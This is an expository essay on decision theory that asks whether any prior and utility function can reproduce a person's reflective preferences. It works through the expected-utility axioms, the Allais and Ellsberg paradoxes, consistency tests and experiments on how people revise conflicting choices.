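# Can an expected-utility maximiser always match what people prefer on reflection?

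## What would count as agreement between a person and an expected-utility maximiser

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Each possible outcome of an option gets a number, higher for better. An option's expected utility is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome, and the right choice is the option with the highest expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, traces the theory to letters that Blaise Pascal and Pierre Fermat exchanged in 1654 about how to divide the stakes when a game of chance ends early. Pascal valued a gamble at its average payout in money. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli objected that an extra coin brings less satisfaction the more coins one already has, so he averaged the "utility" of wealth instead. Two centuries later the mathematician John von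 Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, and after them the statistician Leonard Savage, started from a person's preferences and proved which patterns of preference an expected-utility formula can reproduce.

An expected-utility maximiser is anything that chooses the option with the highest expected utility, whether it is a person with a spreadsheet, a committee or a computer program. It needs a *prior*, which is the probability distribution it starts from before any new evidence comes in, and a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome. The question is whether someone could choose these two inputs so that the maximiser's choices always match what a given person would prefer after careful reflection. Several words in that question are ambiguous, so people can easily end up answering different questions. *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, a forum post on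 AI safety, argues that people in that field argue for or against utility functions without saying which claim they mean.

### A walk, an umbrella and two utility functions

Decision theorists describe a choice with three lists. *Acts* are the things the chooser can do. *States* are the ways the world might be that the chooser cannot control. *Outcomes* are what an act leads to in a state, and the utility function applies to them. The expected utility of an act *A* is

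$$EU(A)=\sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

where the sum runs over the outcomes, $P_A(o)$ is the probability that outcome *o* follows if the chooser does *A*, and $U(o)$ is the utility of *o*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works the formula through for someone who is about to take a long walk and wonders whether to carry an umbrella.

| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
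|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 | 4 |

Leaving the umbrella scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the maximiser takes it. Suppose the forecast and the order of the outcomes stay the same, but the utilities change to 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free. Taking the umbrella then scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the maximiser leaves it.

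So ranking the outcomes from worst to best isn't enough to apply the recipe. We also need to know how far up the scale the middle outcome sits. In the table it is halfway between wet and free, so the umbrella is worth carrying whenever rain is more likely than not. With the second set of numbers it is a third of the way up, so the umbrella is worth carrying only when the chance of rain exceeds two thirds.

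That break-even chance is also how we find the number. Frank Ramsey suggested the method in 1926, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates it with holidays. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. We offer this person a *lottery*, meaning a gamble with stated probabilities, between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until the lottery is exactly as attractive as a sure trip to Bangkok. If this happens at 3/4, and we assign 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff, then Bangkok must get 3/4, because the lottery is worth 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1.

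The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. Utility is "unique up to positive linear transformation", meaning that multiplying a utility function by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change which lottery has the higher expected utility, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which day was hotter. The scale has no natural zero, and it can't be used to compare one person's utilities with another's. One traveller may love Cardiff and another may only dislike it less than the other cities, while both are indifferent at the same 3/4.

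### Two theorems

The holiday method takes for granted that people value a lottery at its expected utility. Why should they? Von Neumann and Morgenstern, who added their proof as an appendix to the second edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, dropped that assumption and put four conditions on preferences between lotteries in its place:

- **Completeness.** The person can compare any two options: one is better, or they are equally good.
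- **Transitivity.** If B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** A preference between two gambles does not change when both are mixed with the same third gamble. Someone who prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam also prefers a coin toss between Bangkok and Cardiff to a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff.

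If a person's preferences among all the lotteries over a finite set of outcomes satisfy the four axioms, there is a utility function whose expected values rank the lotteries exactly as the person does. This function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. If the preferences violate even one of the axioms, no such function exists.

All four axioms have critics. Completeness is doubtful because some people probably can't compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Many people say they wouldn't accept any chance of death, however small, for $10, which would violate continuity, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Independence has the most famous counterexample, a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s.

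In von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries, the probabilities are given, as in a casino. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit has weather statistics at best, and must judge how far to trust them that day. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) derives probabilities as well as utilities from the person's preferences. In its running example, a cook making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Savage treats each act as a rule that assigns an outcome to every state. Breaking the egg into the bowl yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is good, and no omelette and five wasted eggs if it is rotten.

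The example has two states and six different outcomes. Savage's theorem requires preferences over every possible way of assigning an outcome to each state. Even here that makes 36 acts, though the cook can choose from only three and could not perform most of the others.

Savage's first postulate requires preferences to be complete and transitive. The second is an independence condition. If two acts lead to the same outcome in some states, changing that shared outcome does not affect which act is better. The third requires that learning which state obtains never reverses a preference between two outcomes. The fourth requires that the prize does not affect which of two events a person would rather bet on. The fifth rules out people who are indifferent to everything. The sixth requires events of arbitrarily small probability, which a long enough run of coin tosses can supply. The seventh extends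 the result to acts with infinitely many outcomes.

Savage's second postulate is based on the "sure-thing principle". If a businessman would buy a property knowing that the Republican will win the election, and would also buy it knowing that the Democrat will, then he should buy it without knowing who will win. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, point out that Savage offered this only as an informal idea to motivate his formal postulates, though many later writers use the name for the second postulate.

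Savage infers probabilities from preferences between bets. He imagines a man holding two eggs, one brown and one white. An experimenter promises the man a dollar if the egg he picks is good, and will replace both eggs with good ones afterwards, so that only the dollar is at stake. If he picks the brown egg, he treats it as more likely to be good. Comparing the egg with coin tosses puts a number on this judgement. Three tosses of a fair coin have eight equally likely results, so if he would rather stake the dollar on the brown egg than on any five of those results, he gives the egg a probability above 5/8 of being good.

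Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy his postulates, exactly one probability distribution and one utility function (up to the choice of zero and unit) together reproduce the person's whole ranking of acts. The converse is false, because someone might violate the fifth or sixth postulate, which are there to make the probabilities measurable, and still have a probability distribution and utility function that fit. But nothing fits a person who violates the second postulate by letting an outcome that two acts share in some state affect how they rank those acts. The shared outcome adds the same amount to both expected utilities, so it can't change which is higher, whatever the probabilities and utilities.

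A prior and a utility function *represent* a person's preferences when together they rank all the options just as the person does. This implies nothing about the person's psychology. Meacham and Weisberg stress in *Rejecting Representationalism* that a person whose preferences fit the formula need not be a maximiser. They are arguing against using representation theorems to discover people's real beliefs and desires. Their point is no objection here, because a maximiser that agreed with all of somebody's considered preferences would have succeeded even if its numbers corresponded to nothing in that person's head.

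### Considered preference

Many economists identify preference with choice, so people prefer whatever they pick. Preferences are then automatically complete, because anyone who must choose will choose something. Most philosophers instead treat a preference as a judgement that one option is better than another, and they use that judgement to explain the choice. Such judgements can be hasty or ill-informed, and people revise them.

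A *considered preference* is what a person prefers after being informed, hearing the arguments and having time to revise. Savage wrote that if he noticed he preferred a first act to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, he would feel the same discomfort as when he caught himself in a contradiction, and would find that one of the three preferences was "not a preference at all, at any rate not any more". But he also wrote that if someone still holds a pair of preferences that conflict with the sure-thing principle after thorough deliberation, the principle must go or change.

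For this to be a test, the definition of reflection must not mention the axioms. If reflection is complete only once a person's preferences satisfy independence, then considered preferences satisfy independence by definition. It is also unclear whether reflection has a single end point. Someone who heard the same arguments in a different order might settle on different preferences, and then there would be two sets of considered preferences to match.

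*What are we assuming about utility functions?* states the optimistic hypothesis that, given enough time and resources to reflect, a person's values would converge to some utility function. This combines two claims, that reflection converges and that a utility function can express what it converges on. The post rightly distinguishes the hypothesis from the claim that utility functions describe how people choose now. Experiments showing that people choose inconsistently are evidence against the descriptive claim, but may not be evidence against the hypothesis about reflection.

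### One choice, every menu or the whole ranking

Agreement on a single choice means almost nothing because it is so easy to achieve. A utility function that assigns 1 to every outcome the chosen option can lead to and 0 to all others will usually rank that option highest, and a function that assigns every outcome the same number permits any choice.

A person and a maximiser can also agree on the best option in one menu but rank the other options differently. Savage's example is a hot man who would most like a swim, then a shower, then a glass of beer. If he is offered all three, he takes the swim, which doesn't show how he ranks the other two. Asking him afterwards doesn't help, because he would then be comparing a swim and a shower with a swim and a beer. A maximiser that also ranked the swim first but put beer above the shower would agree with him when all three were available and disagree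 when the swim was not. W. Allen Wallis, a colleague of Savage's, suggested a way to learn the full ranking. The man ranks all three, the experimenter draws two at random, and the man gets whichever of the two he ranked higher, so he has a reason to report the whole ranking honestly.

If the maximiser and the person agree on the best option in every menu, including every menu of two, and agree on which options are tied, then they agree on the whole ranking. Someone building a tool for a narrow job might need agreement only on the menus the tool will face. "Always" in the question means agreement on the whole ranking, and the options in it can be very large. Savage counts a *policy*, a complete plan for responding to whatever happens, as a single act. In the extreme case, a person chooses one policy for the rest of their life. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" as a practical demand but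 still considered it the proper subject of the theory.

A person may have no considered preference between two options, but the maximiser will either rank them or treat them as equal, so it cannot reproduce the gap. Richard Jeffrey proposed that rational preferences need only be coherently extendible, meaning that the gaps could be filled without breaking the other requirements. Applied to agreement with a person, this gives a weaker standard, under which the maximiser must never contradict a preference the person actually has. This seems the fairer test, though someone who thinks two options are truly incomparable may still object to a machine that ranks them.

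### Three questions and what would refute a yes to each

The *existence question* is whether some prior and utility function together match all of a person's considered preferences. The *specification question* is whether people can find that pair and write it down. The *maximisation question* is whether maximising an imperfect utility function gives results the person would reject on reflection. Evidence that helps answer one of these questions often doesn't help answer the others.

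Showing that maximising an imperfect utility function does harm requires a specific function, an option that scores highest on it, and a person who rejects that option on reflection. The umbrella choice is a mild example. Suppose the function gives 1 for staying dry and 0 for getting wet, and ignores the nuisance of carrying an umbrella. The maximiser then takes the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above zero, which most walkers would find silly if the chance were one in a thousand. This doesn't show that no utility function matches the walker's preferences, since one with the values 0, 5 and 10 may match them perfectly.

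Specification is easy when there are few outcomes, as with the holidays. Once the utilities of the best and worst outcomes are fixed, each other outcome takes one indifference judgement, so *n* outcomes take *n* − 2. But twenty yes-or-no features can distinguish 1,048,576 outcomes, and nobody will answer a million questions about lotteries. Most of those questions may be unnecessary if the features combine in some simple way. A counterexample to specification would have to show that, even if the fitting pair exists, no method people could carry out would find it, so one team's failure to find it would not be enough.

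To show that no expected-utility maximiser can match a person's considered preferences, someone has to produce considered preferences that no combination of prior and utility function can fit. The failure of one utility function rules out only that function. Maximising average money led to bad choices, so Bernoulli averaged the logarithm of wealth instead. Savage points out that, under the logarithm, a person worth a million dollars would be indifferent between keeping it and a coin toss that would leave them with either ten thousand dollars or a hundred million, which he found "preposterous". He concluded, as Bernoulli's contemporary Gabriel Cramer had, that the utility of money must have an upper limit. Both corrections changed the utility function but kept the rule of maximising its average.

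The order of the quantifiers matters a great deal here. Write *c* for a choice the person makes on reflection, and compare

$$\forall c\ \exists (P,U):\ (P,U)\text{ fits } c \qquad\text{with}\qquad \exists (P,U)\ \forall c:\ (P,U)\text{ fits } c.$$

The first formula lets the numbers change from one choice to the next, so hardly anything could falsify it. People adopt it without noticing. Meacham and Weisberg discuss dieters who give in to a craving. One can always insist that the treat briefly had the highest utility, but if utility reflects every passing impulse, the claim that people maximise it becomes trivial. Savage saw the same danger in explaining away a pilot's pointless stunt by a need to prove his courage. Such an explanation may be true, but it can also save the theory only by making it tautological. The second formula, which is the existence question, requires one fixed pair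 that works for the umbrella, the omelette and every other choice. Buchak draws a related distinction between two readings of "maximise expected utility". It can mean having preferences that some utility function fits, or taking the utility function one already has and maximising its expected value. The axioms are equivalent only to the first reading.

A pair of simple choices can refute the second formula. Suppose a walker believes the forecasts, takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%, and leaves it at home when the chance is 70%. Let getting wet have utility 0, staying dry without an umbrella have utility 1, and staying dry with one have utility *m*. The first choice requires *m* to be at least 0.4, and the second requires it to be at most 0.3. No value of *m* fits both choices, though many fit each one alone.

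Nobody would give up expected utility because of this walker. The walker may distrust the station that issues the 70% forecasts, in which case a different prior would fit. The likelier rain may come with a wind that makes umbrellas unpleasant to use, in which case "dry but encumbered" describes two different outcomes. Most likely, the walker made a mistake and would admit it on being shown the two inequalities. A serious counterexample to existence must rule out all three explanations. The judgements must clash under every prior and every utility function, even when the outcomes are described in all the detail that matters to the person, and people must stand by the judgements after seeing the clash. The best-known candidates are the choices that Allais and, later, Daniel Ellsberg put to their readers.

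## Testing whether any prior and utility function fit a set of judgements

We can show that no utility function fits a set of judgements without trying each function in turn. We write each judgement as an inequality between two expected utilities, then check whether any numbers satisfy all the inequalities at once. The judgements of the walker with the umbrella failed a small test of this kind, because the single unknown *m* had to be at least 0.4 and at most 0.3.

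### How the test works

Start with gambles whose probabilities everyone accepts. List every outcome that appears in any of them and treat the utilities $u_1, u_2, \ldots, u_n$ as unknowns. If a person prefers gamble *A*, which gives outcome *i* with probability $a_i$, to gamble *B*, which gives it with probability $b_i$, then the utilities must satisfy

$$\sum_{i}(a_i-b_i)\,u_i>0.$$

The probabilities are fixed numbers, so the inequality is linear, meaning it only multiplies each unknown utility by a constant and adds the results. Ten judgements give ten such inequalities, and a standard computer program will either find utilities that satisfy them all or show that none exist. *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) uses this check to confirm that pairs of choices conflict with expected utility. It also requires larger sums of money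 to have higher utilities, which adds more linear inequalities.

If a set of strict preferences fails the test, there is always a compact proof of the failure, in which a weighted sum of the inequalities cancels all the utilities and leaves 0 > 0. If we read the weights as probabilities, mixing the preferred gambles in those proportions produces exactly the same lottery as mixing the rejected ones.

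Economists run similar tests on people who divide a budget between assets that pay out in different states of the world. Each choice rejects infinitely many alternatives, but a theorem by Polisson, Quah and Renou, described in Echenique (2019), *New developments in revealed preference theory*, shows that the test only has to consider payoffs that appear in the data, plus zero. With two states and fifty choices, that leaves at most 10,000 linear inequalities to check.

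Unknown probabilities make the test harder to run, because each term is now an unknown probability times an unknown utility and the inequalities are no longer linear. They also make it easier to pass, because the prior can be chosen to fit the choices. Suppose an investor buys more of the payout in the state where payouts cost more. If both states are known to be equally likely, no risk-averse expected-utility maximiser would do that. If the probabilities are up to the investor, he may think the expensive state is more likely. Echenique notes that many of these tests assume risk aversion, so someone might fail them only because they enjoy gambling.

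### Allais's choices

Allais stated his problem in francs, but the dollar version is now more familiar. It involves two choices. The first is between $1 million for sure and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between a 10% chance of $5 million and an 11% chance of $1 million, with nothing otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people take the sure million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second.

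Write $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_5$ for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Taking the sure million requires

$$u_1>0.10\,u_5+0.89\,u_1+0.01\,u_0,\quad\text{so}\quad 0.11\,u_1>0.10\,u_5+0.01\,u_0.$$

Taking the 10% chance of $5 million requires

$$0.10\,u_5+0.90\,u_0>0.11\,u_1+0.89\,u_0,\quad\text{so}\quad 0.10\,u_5+0.01\,u_0>0.11\,u_1.$$

If we set $u_0$ to 0 and $u_5$ to 1, taking the sure million requires $u_1$ above 10/11, and taking the 10% chance of $5 million requires $u_1$ below 10/11. A utility function can therefore fit either choice alone, but not both. For example, a cautious person with $u_1$ at 0.95 takes the sure million and then the 11% chance of a million, while a bolder one with $u_1$ at 0.8 takes the gamble and then the 10% chance of $5 million.

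Mixing the gambles makes the clash easier to see. A coin toss between the two options people usually choose gives the same odds as a coin toss between the two they reject: a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing.

Perhaps the chooser doesn't believe the stated probabilities. We can deal with this by running both choices on a single draw from 100 numbered tickets:

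| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| Gamble | $0 | $5m | $1m |
| 11% chance of $1m | $1m | $1m | $0 |
| 10% chance of $5m | $0 | $5m | $0 |

A chooser who thinks the draw is rigged may give any probability *p* to ticket 1 and any probability *q* to tickets 2–11 together. In each choice, the two options pay the same on tickets 12–100, so those tickets cancel. Preferring the sure million then requires $(p+q)u_1>p\,u_0+q\,u_5$, and the preference in the other choice requires the reverse, so no prior and utility function fit both. This is the violation of Savage's second postulate described earlier, with tickets 12–100 supplying the shared outcome.

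The proof assumes that one person holds both preferences and that at least one of them is strict, since $u_1 = 10/11$ fits someone who is indifferent in both cases. It also assumes that the person's utilities stay the same between the two choices, which they might not if the person had already received the million from one choice before making the other. It doesn't assume that people dislike risk, or even that they prefer more money to less.

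The proof depends most on the assumption that outcomes are only sums of money. It uses one number, $u_0$, for the utility of winning nothing, whether or not the chooser has just turned down a certain million. Someone who would feel bitter regret in that case might say that these are two different outcomes. If "nothing, and regret" has its own utility, the two inequalities no longer conflict, but it is disputed whether we may split outcomes like this.

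### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg's urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in a proportion nobody tells you. Someone will draw one ball, and each bet pays $100 or nothing:

| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet on black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Bet on red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Bet on black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

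Most people seem to prefer betting on red to betting on black, and betting on black or yellow to betting on red or yellow. In both cases they choose the bet whose probability they know. Red has a probability of one third, while the probability of black could be anywhere from zero to two thirds. Black or yellow has a probability of two thirds, while the probability of red or yellow could be anywhere from one third to one.

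Let *w* be the utility of winning $100 and *l* the utility of winning nothing. Yellow pays the same on both sides of each comparison, so it cancels. The preference for red over black requires

$$\big(P(\text{red})-P(\text{black})\big)(w-l)>0,$$

and the preference for black or yellow over red or yellow requires

$$\big(P(\text{black})-P(\text{red})\big)(w-l)>0.$$

If winning is better than losing, red must be both more probable and less probable than black. If losing is better, both inequalities reverse and still conflict. If the prizes are equally good, neither preference can be strict. So no prior and utility function fit both preferences. The proof doesn't depend on thirty of the balls being red, which matters only for explaining why people choose as they do.

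Ellsberg's urn is a problem for more theories than Allais's lotteries are. Someone can reject expected utility but still give each colour a single probability and always take the better chance of $100. Such a person fits into a wider class that economists call "probabilistically sophisticated", meaning people who judge a bet only by the probabilities it gives to each prize and who prefer a better chance of more money. Many people with Allais's preferences could belong to this class, but nobody with Ellsberg's can, so changing how we average the utilities won't make Ellsberg's preferences fit a single prior.

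The proof again assumes that outcomes are sums of money, so $100 won on a known chance is the same prize as $100 won on an unknown one. It also assumes that the prior is the same for all four bets. But a suspicious person may think the experimenter will hear the bet and then fill the urn with as few winning balls as possible. For that person, the probability of black depends on which bet they make, so the two inequalities are about different probabilities.

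### Fitting one utility function to thousands of choices

Allais and Ellsberg designed their questions to make the theory fail. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, analysed choices between pairs of gambles that were not designed for that purpose. They used 9,831 pairs, more than thirty times as many as the largest earlier dataset. The choices came from online workers, and one randomly selected gamble determined each worker's bonus. The full dataset, Choices13K, also includes problems with unknown probabilities.

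Their expected-utility model predicts that the share of people who choose *A* over *B* is

$$P(A)=\frac{e^{\eta\,EU(A)}}{e^{\eta\,EU(A)}+e^{\eta\,EU(B)}},$$

where η controls how reliably people take the option with the higher expected utility. A neural network learned the utility function from the data, so nobody had to guess a formula like Bernoulli's logarithm. The team fitted the model on about 9,000 problems and tested it on about 1,000 new ones, averaging over 50 runs. The learned curve looked much like the ones theorists had drawn by hand, with each extra dollar adding less than the last, but it predicted better than any of their formulas.

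Each rival model relaxes a further restriction. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, also allows for people distorting the probabilities. The table gives the share of test problems on which each model predicted the gamble that most participants favoured.

| Model | What the model can adjust | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | the utility function | 81.41% |
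| Prospect theory | utilities and the weight given to each probability | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | which of two utility functions and two weightings to use for each pair | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | anything about either gamble | 84.81% |

Coin-flipping would score about 50%, so expected utility achieves roughly nine tenths of the unconstrained network's improvement over chance. I think that's impressive for such a simple rule.

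This measure is coarse, though, because a model gets full credit for predicting 51% when the true share is 95%. Peterson and colleagues relied mainly on the squared gap between the predicted and actual shares, to stay consistent with earlier model comparisons. Expected utility did worse than prospect theory on that measure too.

Mullainathan and Rambachan trained a small network on the same data and got a mean squared error of about 0.014, a typical miss of 12 percentage points. They report that this clearly beats expected utility. For comparison, giving the same answer for every problem produced an error of 0.0488, a typical miss of 22 points, in *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026), which uses a slightly different selection of the problems. Some of the network's error must be sampling noise, because a share estimated from 16 people can easily be off by 12 points, and *Cognitive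 Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), an earlier report on the dataset, counted an average of 16 participants per problem.

Later studies found much the same. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* describes an automated search for formulas that balance accuracy against simplicity. The search rediscovered expected utility as one of the simpler formulas and prospect theory as a more complicated one, and a formula of the prospect-theory type reached 82.4%. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) studied two-player games instead of gambles, using over 90,000 decisions from more than 2,400 games. There too, a neural network predicted people's choices better than the leading theories.

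We can't tell from these percentages whether any prior and utility function fit all of a person's preferences. A utility function could agree with someone on 99% of randomly chosen problems even if their choices in a single Allais pair ruled out a perfect fit. Random problems seldom include such a pair, because its two problems have to correspond exactly.

### Searching the data for contradictions

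Mullainathan and Rambachan built a program to look for such pairs of menus. It uses the trained network as a stand-in for people and adjusts the probabilities in the menus until no increasing utility function fits the network's predicted choices. For gambles with two prizes, the program found 881 contradictions. In 753 of them, the network predicted that people would choose a *dominated* gamble, one that has no better chance than another gamble on the menu of reaching any given sum and a worse chance of reaching some. The other 128 were reversals between two menus, including some of a kind that the researchers had not seen in the literature.

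One proof of the new kind comes from a simulated chooser who distorts probabilities. The chooser prefers a sure $7.17 to a gamble that pays $8.98 with a 78% chance and $6.71 otherwise. When the chance of $8.98 is cut to 51%, and the sure $7.17 is replaced with a 55% chance of $8.04 and $7.17 otherwise, the chooser switches to the gamble, even though the gamble is now worse and the alternative is better. Unlike Allais's proof, this one assumes that more money is better.

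The researchers then put 60 of the network's contradictions to 1,047 people, with a bonus that depended on their choices. Between about 6% and 15% of responses violated expected utility, depending on the type of contradiction. In a meta-analysis that Mullainathan and Rambachan cite, only 16% of responses showed Allais's pattern when real money was at stake. Both results are low compared with the claim that "most people" make Allais's choices. Experimenters can't hand out $5 million, so the real-money studies don't settle what people would do with Allais's original prizes, but they are a good reason not to assume that nearly everyone shares Allais's preferences.

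Some of the violations may be slips. If everyone maximised expected utility but sometimes picked the wrong lottery by accident, the typical slip rate needed to explain the responses would be between 4.5% and 13.7%, depending on the type of contradiction. For a few pairs, it would have to be nearly 20%. Another experiment tested whether people switch from a safer gamble to a riskier one when both chances of winning shrink by the same proportion. About 15.6% switched this way, as Allais would expect, but 12.9% switched the opposite way. Because the two rates are similar, the switching looks a lot like noise.

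### Why these choices are not considered preferences

People violated dominance on 14% of the menus in Choices13K, choosing a gamble that gave them a worse chance of more money. Hardly anyone would defend such a choice after a second look, so a model that predicts these choices is partly predicting inattention. The mixture model in the table doesn't use utilities to explain them. When every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, it applies a fixed probability that people will pick the worse one.

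The stakes were small, so participants had little reason to reconsider their choices. A typical example, quoted in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025), is a choice between a dollar for sure and an even chance of two dollars. The main models also fit the choices of a group rather than those of each person, and a group's preferences can be inconsistent even when each member's are consistent. If three people rank three gambles ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No utility function fits those majority preferences, although each person's ranking fits a utility function of its own.

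A perfect fit to such data wouldn't show much either, because the fitted function would reproduce choices that people might take back. To learn what someone prefers on reflection, we have to run the inequality test on that one person's judgements after they have seen where those judgements clash. Allais's pair suits this well because both inequalities fit on a single page, and the person can then say which choice, if either, they want to change.

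## What people choose after seeing that their judgements conflict

Savage himself made Allais's choices when he first saw the problem, at a conference in Paris in 1952. *The Foundations of Statistics* describes how he changed his mind. He laid the gambles out on the 100 numbered tickets described earlier and saw that only the first eleven mattered. On those, both problems offer the same choice between the middle prize for sure and ten chances in eleven of the big one. He preferred the sure prize, so he kept his cautious choice in the first problem and switched to the cautious one in the second. He still felt the attraction of his old preference, but wrote that in reversing it "I have corrected an error". He compared himself to a man who adds a radio to a new car because the extra cost looks trivial, then realises that he would never pay so much for a radio if he already owned the car.

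The tickets show that the two choices conflict, but they don't determine which one to change. Someone who prefers the ten chances in eleven could follow the same steps, keep the bold choice in the second problem and switch to the bold choice in the first.

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, by contrast, Ellsberg reported that some theorists wanted to keep their choices about the urn even after rethinking them in light of the axioms, and he named Savage as one of them. According to Zappia, in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, Savage never really addressed the issue in his published writings, so we have no account of his reasons to compare with the one about Allais. The large recent experiments on revision all gave participants the probabilities, so they provide little evidence about the urn.

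### Reading the case against one's own choice

In one of the first experiments of this kind, in the 1960s, Kenneth MacCrimmon discussed several axioms with participants in free-form conversations (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026, *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*). *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reports that his participants found transitivity compelling and wanted to correct their violations of it. It adds that the early studies had small samples, weak or no incentives, and revision procedures that were loosely structured or guided by the experimenter. Such guidance is a problem because it's hard to talk someone through an apparent mistake without hinting at the right answer.

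In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had 29 participants make a pair of Allais choices and then read a written argument against whatever they had chosen. Those who had violated the sure-thing principle read Savage's reasoning, and those who had respected it read Allais's. When everyone chose again, violating the principle was still the most common pattern. But the money was hypothetical, and the sample was too small to draw much more from the result.

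An experiment at the University of Osnabrück repeated the test with 147 volunteers and real payments. The table shows how many people were in each group before and after reading.

| | Consistent afterwards | Violating afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent at first (read Allais's argument) | 54 | 33 |
| Violating at first (read Savage's argument) | 32 | 28 |

The number of people violating the principle barely changed, from 60 to 61, but 65 people (44%) switched between violating it and following it. Some of this switching may be noise, since no group repeated the choices without reading anything.

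The kind of violation also changed. At first, the violators split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and its reverse (gambling in the first problem and playing safe in the second). Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violators showed Allais's pattern. Nobody had offered an argument for the reverse pattern, and many who started with it dropped it.

Savage's argument persuaded 32 of the 60 people who read it, while Allais's persuaded 31 of 87. More people moved from consistency to Allais's pattern (31) than from his pattern to consistency (16), but this doesn't show that Allais had the better argument, because far more people started out consistent.

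An experimenter's argument carries some authority, and people may go along with it to be polite. This design at least applies that pressure in both directions. In a related experiment, some participants read both arguments and others read only the opposing one. The two groups were about equally willing to switch, so politeness is probably not the main reason people switch.

### Choosing a rule before choosing the gambles

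Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which axioms they wanted to follow before showing them any gambles. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, saw each axiom as a rule about coloured circles that stood for unknown gambles. If they selected a rule, it would make a later choice for them, possibly for real money; otherwise they would make that choice themselves. Six of the rules were standard axioms, and six others were their opposites, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C rather than A". Participants selected the standard rules about 85% of the time and the reversed ones about 10% of the time.

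Wanting to follow a rule did not help people follow it. Of those who selected independence, 75% broke it at least once when choosing between gambles. The researchers then showed participants each conflict between a rule they had selected and the gambles they had picked. Participants could change their picks, give up the rule, do both or leave everything alone. The table gives the main results, including some from a second experiment with 500 people online. "Irrelevant alternatives" is the rule that someone who picks A from a menu of A, B and C should also pick A from a menu of A and B.

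| Rule the person had selected | Conflicts | Changed the gambles to fit | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Reversed independence | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |
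| Independence (online) | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Reversed independence (online) | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck take the first row as evidence that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. That seems right for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. The evidence is much weaker for independence, the axiom that matters for Allais. In the online experiment, people changed their gambles to fit independence exactly as often as they changed them to fit its opposite, so the changes weren't due to any special appeal of independence.

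We can't treat the conflicts that people left alone as deliberate rejections either. Participants left 49% of the dominance conflicts alone, though hardly anyone would argue for taking a worse chance of the same money. Fatigue and confusion could also explain the 47% left alone for independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck found some signs of fatigue. In a version where choosing for oneself cost $1, participants left 33% of conflicts alone at their first opportunity to revise and 65% at their last. In the main experiment, the share rose only from 31% to 40%, which could be chance.

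Online participants who scored higher on a test of reflection were more likely to give up the independence axiom and less likely to change their gambles to fit it. The test consisted of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, which psychologists use to measure how readily people check their first thoughts. Of those with above-average scores, 30% gave up the axiom and 27% changed their gambles, compared with 17% and 36% of those with below-average scores. People who gave up the axiom also took longer to make their first click, 41 seconds against 28 for those who changed their gambles. This might mean that they thought harder, or just that they were confused.

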